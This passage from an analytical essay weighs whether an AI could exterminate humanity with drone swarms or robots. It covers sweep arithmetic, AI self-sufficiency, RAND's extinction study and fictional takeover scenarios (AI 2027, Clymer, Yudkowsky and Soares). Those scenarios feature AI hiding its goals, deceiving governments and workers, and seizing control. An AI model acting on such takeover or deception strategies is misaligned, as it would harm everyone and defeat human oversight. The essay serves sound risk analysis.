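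The largest omission in Aguirre's calculation is the difficulty of finding people. It assumes that every drone has a victim within reach, which is reasonable for the first wave in a crowded city. Soldiers at the front are also in a known area, where reconnaissance drones watch the same few kilometres day and night. But someone who has left home, thrown away their phone and moved into a forest would be much harder to find.

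### Why the last survivors are the hard part

Suppose the drones attack in sweeps, each covering the whole world and killing a fixed share *k* of the people still alive. After *n* sweeps the number of survivors is

8.2 billion × (1 − *k*)^*n*

If each sweep kills 90 percent of the people still alive, the first leaves 820 million, the second 82 million and the third 8.2 million. The expected number of survivors falls below one after ten sweeps, or after 33 if each sweep kills 50 percent. Extinction could come earlier, after about seven sweeps at 90 percent or 23 at 50 percent, because the thousand or so people left might be too few to revive the species.

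If each sweep killed 90% of the people still alive, the first would kill 7.4 billion and the seventh about 7,400, although both would have to cover the same area. Before the seventh sweep, 8,200 people would be left, or an average of one for every 18,000 square kilometres of land, an area a little smaller than Wales. They would not be spread evenly, and the AI might know where to look for some of them, but it would need to search about as much for those few thousand people as for the first billion.

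A constant rate is also unrealistic, because the easiest people to find die first. Those left are the best hidden, the most remote and the most careful, and they have learned from what happened to everyone else. Soldiers adapt in the same way. RBC-Ukraine reports that Russian troops no longer advance in groups of 30 to 50 because there are so many drones.

Suppose instead that the first sweep kills 90 percent of people and each later sweep is four-fifths as effective as the one before, so the second kills 72 percent of the survivors, the third 58 percent and so on. The population falls below ten million after 11 sweeps, but about 6.6 million people survive however many sweeps follow. The four-fifths figure is arbitrary. If the kill rate fell to 10 percent and then stayed there, the drones would kill everyone after about 165 sweeps. The outcome therefore depends mostly on whether some people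 can stay hidden indefinitely, which nobody can work out from the number of drones produced.

Some places would be especially hard for drones to clear. Turchin lists remote islands and submarines as refuges. He calls submarines the best-protected refuges ever built, able to stay submerged for six months or more, but adds that underwater drones could hunt them. He also says that only a few people would survive there, and that they would have to restart civilisation. Their chances might be poor, but drones would have to kill them too in order to kill everyone.

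In *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?*, Archer (2026) makes the same case without the arithmetic. He argues that people live in "little towns in the middle of nowhere" as well as in cities, and that they would shoot down drones, jam their signals, cut the power and blow up the factories. He admits that he hasn't proved a superintelligent AI could not overcome these difficulties.

### When a swarm could become a global catastrophe

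Turchin turned the usual objections to the killer-drone scenario into a list of conditions. He thinks swarms could become a global risk only if all of these hold:

- A basic drone costs less than $10, and perhaps less than $1.
- Drones can travel more than 1,000 kilometres, possibly with the help of larger carrier drones.
- They outnumber their targets and can get through defences.
- Superintelligence arrives at least several years after cheap, miniature software that can steer a drone and find targets.
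- Governments build huge swarms, probably during an intense arms race or a world war, and then use them against civilians or lose control of them through a cyberattack or a mistaken order.

Turchin bases the price condition on a budget of $100 billion, taken as a safe upper limit for what a superpower would spend on such a weapon. That would buy one $10 drone for each of ten billion people, with no allowance for failures. No drone sold today is close to that price once it carries a warhead and the necessary computer. Long range and low price are also hard to combine, since only the larger drones can fly 1,000 kilometres. The drone arms race has begun, but Russia and Ukraine are building drones to fight each other, not to kill everyone.

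Turchin says drone swarms would be the main danger only if superintelligence came late, because a superintelligent AI would have better weapons. This condition fits the extermination scenario awkwardly, since an AI that wanted everyone dead would be most likely to use drones if it could take over an army but could not invent a better weapon. Turchin describes such a case, a "young AI" that has no time to develop its own weapons and uses the robots that people have already built.

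Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* finds that a different type of catastrophe dominates at each level of AI capability. According to Maas and colleagues, Turchin and Denkenberger think that large enough drone swarms could be a global catastrophic risk, and that a command error could make autonomous armies do similar damage, but that broad instability is more likely.

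Turchin estimates the chance that drone swarms would cause extinction at about 1 percent. He doesn't derive this figure from a model, so it is best read as "possible but unlikely". He thinks drones are much more likely to contribute to a wider disaster, such as a world war in which nuclear weapons destroy cities and bunkers, biological weapons reach remote populations, and drones attack the people in between.

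### Faster production, more time, less resistance

The strongest objection to this scepticism is that drone production can grow very quickly. Ukrainian output has roughly doubled every year since 2023. Ukraine's defence ministry announced in October, in a press release Powers cites, that its procurement agency had contracted for 5.5 times as many drones so far in 2026 as in the same period of 2025, and that deliveries had grown almost 3.7 times. Russia plans to increase its production by three million drones in a year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026). Douglas Barrie of the International Institute for Strategic Studies explains in Ukrainian News' *Russia sharply increases drone production* that drones need fewer resources than traditional weapons and that their production is easy to scale up.

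If Ukraine and Russia doubled their combined drone output every year from 17 million in 2026, their cumulative total would reach 16.4 billion in 2035. They would make almost nine billion in that year alone, nearly six times the number of phones China made in 2025. An industry that made drones at the rate China makes phones would take almost eleven years to reach the same total. Both are physically possible, and drones would get cheaper as production grew. Turchin's rule of thumb is that a thousandfold increase in production cuts the cost of each unit to a seventh. That would lower the price of a $700 drone to Aguirre's figure of $100.

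But forecasts of this kind have a poor record. In 2018 Turchin cited a projection that 67 million consumer drones would be sold in 2021, but actual sales in 2020 were about five million. He also thought industry might be able to make tens of billions of small military drones in the 2020s. Production is easiest to double when it starts low and wartime budgets are funding it. A programme a thousand times larger than today's would also be impossible to hide, and people would have years to ask what the drones were for.

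Maas and colleagues also consider overcoming the shortage by arming each drone with something that kills dozens or thousands of people, but they say the supply of those weapons would then become the limit. The drones would also become a delivery system for a different kind of weapon, which a later section compares with drones.

A second reply is that an AI need not hurry. Boredom or a lost election would not stop it, and it could wait for bad weather to pass, for food to run out and for people to leave their cellars. This considerably weakens the objections about weather and shelter, but does less to answer the one about distance. Turchin expects a self-charging drone to take several years to cross a continent. If each sweep took three years, ten would take thirty, and survivors would have that time to learn how the drones behaved, sabotage them and raise children used to living with them.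 Waiting helps the AI only if its drones last longer than the survivors' hiding places, which the next section considers.

Finally, an AI might only need the drones to break resistance, which is much more realistic than using them to kill everyone. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine describes "kill zones" in parts of the front, where enemy vehicles cannot move without heavy losses. An AI that created similar zones around the main power stations, ports and government buildings could paralyse a country without searching for people in hiding. It would need perhaps millions of drones rather than billions, and most people would probably stop fighting long before the majority had been killed.

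But an AI that stopped there would have taken over without exterminating humanity. Billions of people would still be alive. To kill them, it would have to start sweeping for them with drones, or use another method, such as a pandemic, and send drones only after the survivors.

### Mass killing and extinction

Drones could now cause a global catastrophe by the standard that Maas and colleagues use. Their main practical reason for doubt was a shortage of drones, which has largely ended. By Ukrainian figures, FPV drones already kill or wound more than 200,000 Russian soldiers a year. At that rate, casualties would exceed a million in five years, though not all would be deaths and nearly all would be in one region. A war between larger countries, fought in several regions with drones made at the present rate or faster, could plausibly meet the standard.

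Extermination by drones still isn't the most likely outcome of any particular war. Governments that want to destroy a city have nuclear weapons, and those that want to win a battle usually target soldiers. Maas and colleagues doubt that a terrorist group could build up to a global attack without being noticed, and growth in state drone production doesn't change that.

The use of autonomous weapons for genocide or mass repression inside a country deserves more attention, though they mention it only as needing further research. Many of the obstacles above do not apply in this case. The victims are close by and have no air defences, and the government already has lists of their names and addresses. A government with a few million drones could kill a large part of a minority without needing many soldiers to agree. The death toll could pass a million, but killing within a single country would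 not count as a global catastrophe under a definition that requires several regions to be affected.

Extinction by drones alone is very unlikely, and making drones cheaper would remove only one of the obstacles. At $1 per drone, the total cost on Aguirre's assumptions would fall from $3.3 trillion to $33 billion, which many governments could afford, but the drones would still have to cross oceans, get into buildings and find people in hiding. They would have to continue until hardly anyone was left, with each search killing fewer people as the population shrank. An AI would need much better sensors, much longer range and machines that kept working for years or decades while the economy that built them collapsed.

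## Whether machines could carry on without people

Lithium batteries lose much of their capacity after several hundred charges, so a drone that recharged every day would need a new battery at least every two or three years. A thirty-year hunt for survivors would take at least ten sets of batteries per drone, as well as new motors and chips. People make all of these things today. The claim that machines could carry on without people means that machines could make them instead.

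Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human died (*Self-sufficient AI*, 2026). That population includes the chips it runs on, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that keep the industry going. The extermination scenario requires a little less, since an AI could kill everyone and then carry on without growing. But hardware wears out, so even a fixed number of machines would need factories to replace them.

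### From a failed server to its replacement

Suppose a processor fails in one of the servers that an AI runs on.

1. Monitoring software detects the fault and moves the work to another server, without human help.
2. A technician finds the right rack, pulls out the server and fits a new processor from the storeroom.
3. When the storeroom runs low, lorries, ships and aircraft bring more processors. They need crews, fuel, roads and ports.
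4. A chip factory makes the processors by etching circuits into thin wafers of silicon. It needs extremely pure water, special gases, a steady power supply and engineers who know each machine's quirks.
5. Other companies make the wafers and the lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. The lithography machines have their own suppliers and repair crews.
6. Mines supply very pure quartz for the wafers, and copper and other metals for everything else. They need excavators, tyres and more fuel.

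A data centre could survive for a while without steps 2 to 6. If 5 percent of its servers failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still be working after 13 years. Electricity is a much more urgent problem. Backup generators usually have fuel for a few days, coal and gas plants need constant deliveries, and storms bring down power lines. Cooling systems also need someone to clean filters and mend pumps. A few computers beside a field of solar panels might run for years after the last person died, but AI on anything like its present scale would probably stop within days or weeks.

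Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, pointed out in 2023 that few if any robots could fix overhead power lines or underground cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. Driverless vehicles have improved a lot since then, but people still do most of these other jobs.

### Why Skynet attacked too early

Alexey Turchin argues that an AI would need robotic infrastructure that works without people before it could kill everyone and survive. It could kill everyone without such infrastructure, but it would then lose power. It could also rule the world without robots by getting people to work for it.

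An AI that openly built robots to replace people would be in danger, because other countries would have time to work out what the robots were for and bomb them. Its computers would be in a limited number of data centres that need constant electricity, which people can live without. Turchin thinks this is why some accounts of extinction rely on nanotechnology, meaning microscopic machines that copy themselves and that an AI might build quickly and in secret.

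He also considers a world where such machines are impossible. An AI might then take over one country, rule it through human figureheads and build its robots before attacking anyone. He suggests this could take about a year, that chip factories would be the main difficulty, and that the infrastructure would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy. A year seems far too short, since a single advanced chip factory usually takes several years to build.

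By this reasoning, the humanoid robots in the Terminator films make more sense than Skynet's nuclear war. Turchin expects an AI to want humanoids, though to operate machinery made for human hands rather than to fight. Skynet started the war before it could replace its own machines, and the war would have destroyed most of the world's chip production. Čapek's robots made a similar mistake when they killed the people who might have rediscovered their formula.

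Turchin's readers have suggested several ways around the requirement. One is for a single remotely operated robot to scavenge car parts and build a second, after which the two might build four. Rooftop solar panels, which last 25 years or more, could power them. But a robot made from scrap would probably be clumsier than its maker, and its own copies clumsier still, and the original would meanwhile wear out. A thousand good robots in an intact factory would have a much better chance.

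An AI might also manage with simpler manufacturing. Today's supply chains are complicated partly because people want huge quantities of goods at low prices. An AI that needed only some chips could draw the circuits with a beam of electrons, which is far slower than printing them with light but may need simpler equipment. This is a good reason to think today's economy is larger than the minimum an AI would need. However, nobody has tried to run such a small economy, and slow production would leave fewer chips to control the robots.

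Forced human labour is more realistic, since slavery lasted for centuries and most employees already follow instructions from a computer. But an AI that relied on forced workers would have to keep them alive, so its takeover could turn into an extermination only after robots replaced them.

Finally, an AI that wanted only human extinction, or something else it could finish before it stopped running, might not care whether it survived. It would then need no infrastructure to keep it running after humans were extinct. Drones would still suit it badly, because the search for survivors could outlast its power supply. Indifference to survival therefore makes extinction by a faster weapon more plausible, but makes extinction by drones only slightly more so.

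### How long until AI does not need people

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI could sustain itself without people. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and wrote in an earlier post that it might arrive within five. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 percent chance it will never happen.

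Much of the disagreement is about whether robots are limited by their software or their hardware. Cotra leans towards software, since companies already make thousands of humanoid robots and better AI might make them useful. Lee puts more weight on hardware. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a human body heals itself and can work for decades, while a robot prototype might run for an hour or two on one charge and need repairs after a few days. Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

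Lee bases this caution on experience. Six years before the debate, he saw delivery robots on a university campus in Virginia and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot, but the robots still haven't spread that far. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because delivering lunch earns little, whereas automating chip production could relieve a shortage that is holding back the whole AI industry. Lee replies that most routine work in chip factories is probably automated already, and that the remaining workers are there for their expertise.

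His other main argument is about that expertise. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could relearn it by trial and error. The first answer is stronger in an extermination scenario, because an AI that had killed all the experts and was learning by trial and error would be using up chips it could not yet replace.

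They also disagree about how many people would still be needed once millions of robots did most of the work. Cotra guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions of people and thinks thousands might eventually be enough. Lee expects the number to stay much higher because the jobs robots can't finish are scattered around the world, and someone would have to be at each site, such as a mine in Chile that supplies an essential material.

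Both expect a weaker form of independence to come first, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI tells them. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he doubts people would put up with it.

Cotra adds that a superintelligent AI might do without robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks that could take decades. If Cotra is right, AI might become independent of people sooner, but an AI with that technology would have little use for drones.

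### What robots could do in 2026

Production of humanoids is growing fast from a low base. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Counterpoint's total passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives another research firm's count for the first half as nearly 25,000. A Chinese industry group claims more than 40,000 for China alone in the same half, but 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, notes that the group did not disclose how it counted.

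Ordinary industrial robots are far more common. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025 and forecasts 655,000 for 2026. But most industrial robots in China are fixed machines that do one job, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies the country. They need people to bring them parts and repair them.

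Counterpoint Research expects humanoid shipments to exceed 50,000 in 2026. If shipments started at 50,000 and doubled every year, the cumulative total would pass 100 million, the lower of Lee's two figures, in 2036. That would fit Cotra's timescale, provided the robots lasted. Let *w* be the years of robot labour it takes to make one robot, including the mining and the parts, and *L* its working life in years. Then

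share of robot labour spent on replacing robots = *w* ÷ *L*

Suppose a worker as fast as a human could make a replacement robot in six months. MERICS quotes the founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese manufacturer, as saying that humanoids in factories are "only half as efficient as humans", so a robot would take a year. If robots lasted ten years, they would spend 10 percent of their time replacing themselves, leaving the rest for power stations and mines. If they lasted a month, each replacement would take twelve times as much labour as a robot could do in its life, and the robot population would collapse.

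Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports Elon Musk saying that Tesla still has to make sure its humanoid robot doesn't wear out after a month of use, so a month is not an absurd figure. Musk also listed the AI and the hands as unsolved problems, so Tesla's experience supports both Cotra and Lee. The company has installed most of a production line for a million robots a year, but expects to take at least another year to reach that rate.

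Building robots may not be the slowest part of replacing human workers. The Chinese company PrimeBOT took only two weeks to go from its 5,000th personal robot to its 10,000th, according to Zhang's *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* (2026). Getting robots to do useful work unaided is harder. The industry site HumanoidMegaHub attributes most of the growth in the third quarter to theme parks, shops and public venues, where robots don't need to be able to repair things to be popular.

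Robots get their best factory results on single, repeated tasks. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot that completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to its maker. Another, from the sewing technology company Aitu, correctly separates pieces of one type of fabric 97 percent of the time, but Aitu's general manager says such robots still can't run a whole production process without people.

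Robots can also be slow. Aitu's chief executive says in 羊城晚报's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026) that the company's robot is 20 to 30 percent as efficient as a person. According to the article, even tightening screws is difficult for robots, because threads run in different directions and an experienced mechanic adjusts by hand when a nut is slightly the wrong size. Veteran workers can also diagnose a machine by its noise or vibration, which robots have not yet learned to do.

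A 97 percent success rate is useful if someone is there to deal with the other 3 percent. With nobody to correct mistakes, a process of 100 steps, each with that success rate, would succeed only about 5 percent of the time. Robots that had to keep a power grid running without people would need to make far fewer errors or be able to recover from them.

Machines are therefore a long way from independence today and seem unlikely to reach it within five years. Ten years is harder to rule out, because Lee's timescale comes from a period when people did nearly all the engineering, and robots may improve much faster if AI takes over much of that work.

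### How people could lose this protection

As long as AI depends on people, killing everyone would defeat almost any goal it might have. An AI built to make paperclips would soon have to stop making them if it exterminated humanity today, and one that killed people to avoid being switched off would lose its electricity supply anyway. An AI capable of planning an extermination would probably realise this, but one that overestimated its robots might kill everyone before it failed.

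Dependence on human workers gives a misaligned AI a reason to wait, and to appear helpful in the meantime. It offers little protection against takeover, since Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could control the world while people still did important physical work. The protection would also weaken as the AI came to need fewer workers. Tens of millions of workers in many countries would be hard to control, but an AI might be able to bribe, threaten or deceive a few thousand. It could then kill nearly everyone else without endangering its power supply, and kill the remaining workers once robots could replace them.

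Companies could make it possible for machines to carry on without people, even if no AI plotted it. Chinese garment factories are testing robots because they can't recruit enough people, and 羊城晚报 reports that the carmaker BYD plans to put more than 20,000 humanoids in its own factories in 2026. Chipmakers and data-centre owners have similar reasons to automate. Cotra expects them to automate as fast as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once AI was capable enough. Each company would be trying to cut costs or increase output, but together they would remove AI's main practical reason to keep people alive.

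### Whether anyone would notice

A secret robot army would be very hard to build. In a reply to readers of Understanding AI, Lee imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. Like Walsh, he expects it to have trouble getting permits for large factories, and he thinks some of its employees would inform on it. On a remote island, it would first have to build ports and airports, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small workshops around the world might produce plenty of small arms, but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war.

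This argument is convincing about weapons, but factory and repair robots have legitimate buyers. An AI that wanted more of them could help companies design and sell them. Turchin accepts that a robotic build-up would have to look peaceful, and gives factory robots like Tesla's as an example. Everyone could see that such a build-up was making AI able to manage without people, but it would look the same whether or not any AI had dangerous aims.

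Measuring how much AI systems depend on people would still be useful. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole chain of AI production and track how many people could die without affecting the AI systems. Lee would watch the number, price and repairability of humanoids. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people still had an essential role. Cotra is less sure that it would show this, because specialised machines could also replace many workers. Her measure is better in principle because it tracks dependence directly, but the data would be difficult to compile. Cotra expects that even with good data, there will be a period when nobody can tell whether the few remaining workers are irreplaceable.

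Governments would also have to be willing to act. One reader of Understanding AI proposed banning robots with human-level dexterity, so that computers would still need people. Another suggested a milder rule, under which repair robots would take orders only from an operator on site, who might control ten of them. The first reader objected that inspectors could test a robot's dexterity but would struggle to tell whether it was secretly connected to the internet. Either rule would be expensive, and countries that ignored it would gain an advantage. Governments would need to act while people could still run the power stations and the food supply themselves, because once robots did that work, switching them off could harm people almost as much as it harmed the AI.

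## Extinction scenarios that rely on other weapons

Most people who work out in detail how an AI could kill everyone choose disease as the main weapon, because an infection spreads from person to person, while a drone has to find each victim. Few choose drones, though drones and other robots still appear in these scenarios, mostly as workers, soldiers or hunters of the last survivors.

### What RAND found

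The study that Vermeer proposed at RAND appeared in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. They tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". One convincing scenario would have refuted it, and they looked for one in nuclear war, pathogens and geoengineering, which here means deliberately overheating the planet.

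According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the RAND study describes three ways AI could lead to nuclear war. A government could include AI in its decisions about nuclear weapons, much as the Americans do in *Colossus*. An AI could deceive the people with authority to launch, using propaganda about an enemy or false technical data. Or it could gain control of launch systems over a network, if safeguards were weak.

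RAND found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries, some people would probably survive. Humanity is too dispersed for the explosions to hit everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

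The team was more worried about pathogens. Vermeer thinks engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone they infected. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to reach them another way. It would also need people or very capable robots to do the physical work. RAND could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction or rule it out.

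The study also describes a scenario in which an AI uses drones to spread a disease. The AI would then not need a drone for every victim. But the disease, not the drones, would kill people, and those in hiding would be just as hard to find.

Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction even if an AI accelerated it, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, a few hundred million tonnes of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. That is less than the weight of plastic people make each year, but more than a hundred times the weight of the 16.4 billion small drones in Aguirre's calculation.

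The geoengineering plot would be hard to keep secret. In 2018 scientists reported that someone was releasing about 13,000 tonnes a year of a banned ozone-destroying gas, and others later traced much of it to eastern China. The plot would need more than ten thousand times that amount, so it would probably be discovered early.

RAND calls geoengineering with gases a true extinction threat and a "potential falsification" of its hypothesis, but the hypothesis narrowly held because it is unclear how AI would help to bring this about. AI could play a role in a pandemic, but a pandemic might not kill everyone.

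Examining each weapon separately may also make extinction look harder than it is. The study notes that a less lethal disease could still lead to extinction if nuclear weapons then destroyed the surviving population centres. A small remaining population would also be more vulnerable to natural disasters. Nobody has calculated how much such combinations would raise the risk.

In all three cases, RAND concluded that the AI would fail unless it had all four capabilities Vermeer lists, including the aim of causing extinction and the ability to carry on without people. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes halting AI development, because people care about its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics.

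These precautions would help whether the attacker was an AI or a person. The study gives less support to the argument against a halt, because it estimated neither the benefits of AI nor the probability that an AI would try to kill everyone.

### Control first, killing later

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on threats to humanity, included among its objections to the study that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three known methods. This is fair, but researchers can't test a weapon that nobody has thought of, and the possibility that one exists is not evidence that it does.

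The more important objection is that those who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. Instead, they show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. An AI could do the same and, once in control, could cause extinction by any means and over any period. It might also manipulate the news so that people did not resist, or steal money and hire people to do what it needed.

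The Observatory cites the bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, after which the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. It says the bombing killed 1,150 people, which is about 0.013 percent of the country's population. The same share of the world's population today would be about one million people, and drones could already kill that many.

But the bombing was only one reason the Netherlands surrendered. A German army had invaded four days earlier and broken through the main Dutch defences, and the Germans threatened to bomb Utrecht next. Even then, the Dutch government had fled to London, and its navy and colonies stayed in the war. Britain, protected by the sea, did not surrender even though the Blitz of 1940–41 killed more than 40,000 civilians, a share of its population more than six times the Dutch share. The number of deaths it takes to make a country surrender depends on whether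 it can still defend itself and what it expects from the victor.

The occupation that followed the surrender supports the Observatory's argument better than the surrender itself. The Germans and their helpers murdered about 102,000 Jews from the Netherlands, roughly three-quarters of the country's Jewish population. They used Dutch population records and the work of Dutch officials, police and railway staff. Far more people were killed under occupation than in Rotterdam, and control of the country made these murders much easier.

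The occupiers did not intend to kill most of the population, though, and most people could expect to live if they obeyed. People would have no reason to surrender to an AI they knew wanted everyone dead, so an AI with that aim would have to hide it even after winning.

Time would help with most of the obstacles RAND identified, because an AI in secure control could spend decades building robots and looking for isolated communities. In reply to a reader, the Observatory says the AI would have billions of years, since nobody would be likely to take back control. Human survival would then depend much more on whether the AI still wanted people dead than on what it could do.

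The Observatory is right that RAND's result is not reassuring about AI in general, but as one of the Observatory's readers points out, RAND deliberately limited the study to methods of extinction. Within that scope, the study is useful evidence against the idea that an AI could easily kill everyone in a single attack.

### Three stories about the end

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a robot buildup precedes human extinction. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds an AI that develops its own goals and designs a successor to serve them. China's leading AI is also misaligned. Each country's AI persuades its government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both governments respond by handing over more of their armed forces and industry to the AIs.

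At first the AI needs human workers to build factories, and it instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028 the new zones are producing a million robots a month, and by 2029 both countries have swarms of insect-sized drones. The two AIs then arrange a peace treaty under which a single shared system replaces them, but that system secretly serves their goals rather than those of either country.

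The robot economy keeps growing until people are in its way. In mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone in a biological attack, and drones kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and on submarines. Robots scan the victims' brains and store copies for possible study or revival.

By this point in the story, everyone knows the AI could easily defeat any human resistance. It has robots on every continent, a supply chain of its own and no rival. If drones were the best weapon for killing everyone, this AI would be ideally placed to use them, but in the story it uses disease.

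They also cover the hardest part, killing the survivors, only briefly. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would replace only four of the ten drone sweeps calculated earlier, each of which kills 90 percent of the people still alive. The other six sweeps would have to find people who were isolated and knew they were in danger. The story makes this more plausible by giving the AI an economy that can support a search for as long as necessary.

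The fully robotic economy is the story's boldest assumption. Factories worldwide installed about 50,000 industrial robots a month in 2025, and the story requires twenty times that rate within three years. The writers argue that a car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, and that a fully robotic economy might copy itself as fast. But a car factory doesn't make its own machine tools or computer chips, and weight is a poor measure of the parts that Lee thinks would take longest to replace.

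The writers, who include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, call the scenario their "best guess" and say they aimed for "predictive accuracy". They held about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, and received comments from more than 100 people. They say their forecast up to the end of 2026 is much better grounded than the rest, and they compare writing the later chapters to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The attack is in the last chapter, so it is among the least certain parts.

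In November 2025 they added a note to correct a misunderstanding about timing. It explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. The note did not change how the story ends.

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, by AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, the killing happens before the robots appear. An AI called U3 takes control of its developer's computers and spreads to other countries. It plants false intelligence to bring the United States and China to the edge of war, then imitates a military commander and orders an American ship to attack. The deception resembles that in RAND's nuclear case, but the war stays conventional because officials become suspicious.

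U3 next releases engineered diseases. The human staff in its laboratories had believed they were working for an ordinary company. As governments collapse, U3 offers vaccines to countries that surrender. Criminals and cult members work in its hidden bases. Drones, missiles and armed robots help it defeat the world's remaining armies, while human soldiers round up survivors.

In the story, three percent of humanity is still alive in January 2027. That is about 246 million people, too many for RAND to count this as extinction. By 2031 robots outnumber human workers and U3 could kill everyone who remains, but it keeps them in glass domes because it has "a grain of morality" left. The story describes a takeover and a global catastrophe that humanity survives.

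One of Clymer's readers objected that 3 percent of humanity could not keep the necessary industry running. The 246 million survivors would outnumber the tens of millions of people Cotra guesses AI now depends on, but too few of them might have the skills U3 would need to rebuild. If the diseases killed at random, only about 3 percent of chip engineers and power-station staff would survive. They would also be starving, and many would be far from any working factory.

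Clymer calls the story his "worst nightmare" and says he expects AI progress to be slower and easier to control than it depicts. Halfway through, he admits that he is 22, has not studied biology seriously since school, and is probably "wildly off" about the details.

The third story comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who are much more confident about the outcome. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that people would lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). The middle of the book follows Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, Sable kills humanity with a cancer engineered in a laboratory, first targeting AI researchers, who would presumably be among the people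 best able to recognise what it was doing.

Penguin (2025), the publisher of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the book's story as "one possible extinction scenario". Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore much less committed to the cancer in the story than to the conclusion in their title, and showing that the disease is impossible would not refute the book. But if the story's details don't matter, the story can't be evidence for the conclusion either.

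| Story | What kills most of the victims | What robots and drones do | Who survives | What the writers claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | A biological attack | Build the AI's economy, then kill the survivors | Nobody, apart from stored brain scans | A best guess at one of many possible futures |
| Clymer | Engineered diseases and the collapse that follows | Fight armies, then replace human workers | About 3 percent, whom the AI keeps alive | A plausible nightmare, not a prediction |
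| Yudkowsky and Soares | An engineered cancer | They are not the main weapon | Nobody | One possible route to an outcome they expect unless AI development stops |

All three stories rely on biology, but they are not independent judgements. Clymer thanks Kokotajlo and another writer of *AI 2027* for conversations that inspired his story, and all the writers belong to the same small field. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book, says most AI safety advocates expect a superintelligence to be able and inclined to dominate the world, but disagree more about extinction. Clymer's ending fits that description better than the other two endings do.

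Robots matter most in these scenarios as replacements for human workers. An AI might not have to build them if people had already bought millions. In a paper on robotics and advanced AI, RAND warns that such robots might be only "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. RAND also says the benefits of robots will probably outweigh the risks in most settings, and existing security practices could reduce the danger if companies applied them properly.

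RAND has also studied how the United States should respond to such a threat. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-wrote, describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. The scenario is closer to the films than anything in the extinction study, but the exercise was meant to prepare a government's response, not to find out whether robots could kill everyone.

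### If the defenders have advanced AI too

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts most of the scenario for the sake of argument but disputes its ending. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. Medicine in the same scenario cures cancer and ageing by 2029, and he argues that a world capable of this should also be much better at stopping a disease.

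He suggests cleaner indoor air, faster detection of infections and stronger immune systems. His rough guess is that better air would cut transmission fourfold, that telling people promptly when they were infected would cut it threefold, and that a modest boost to immunity would cut it by a factor of 1.5. If the effects multiply, the total reduction is

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

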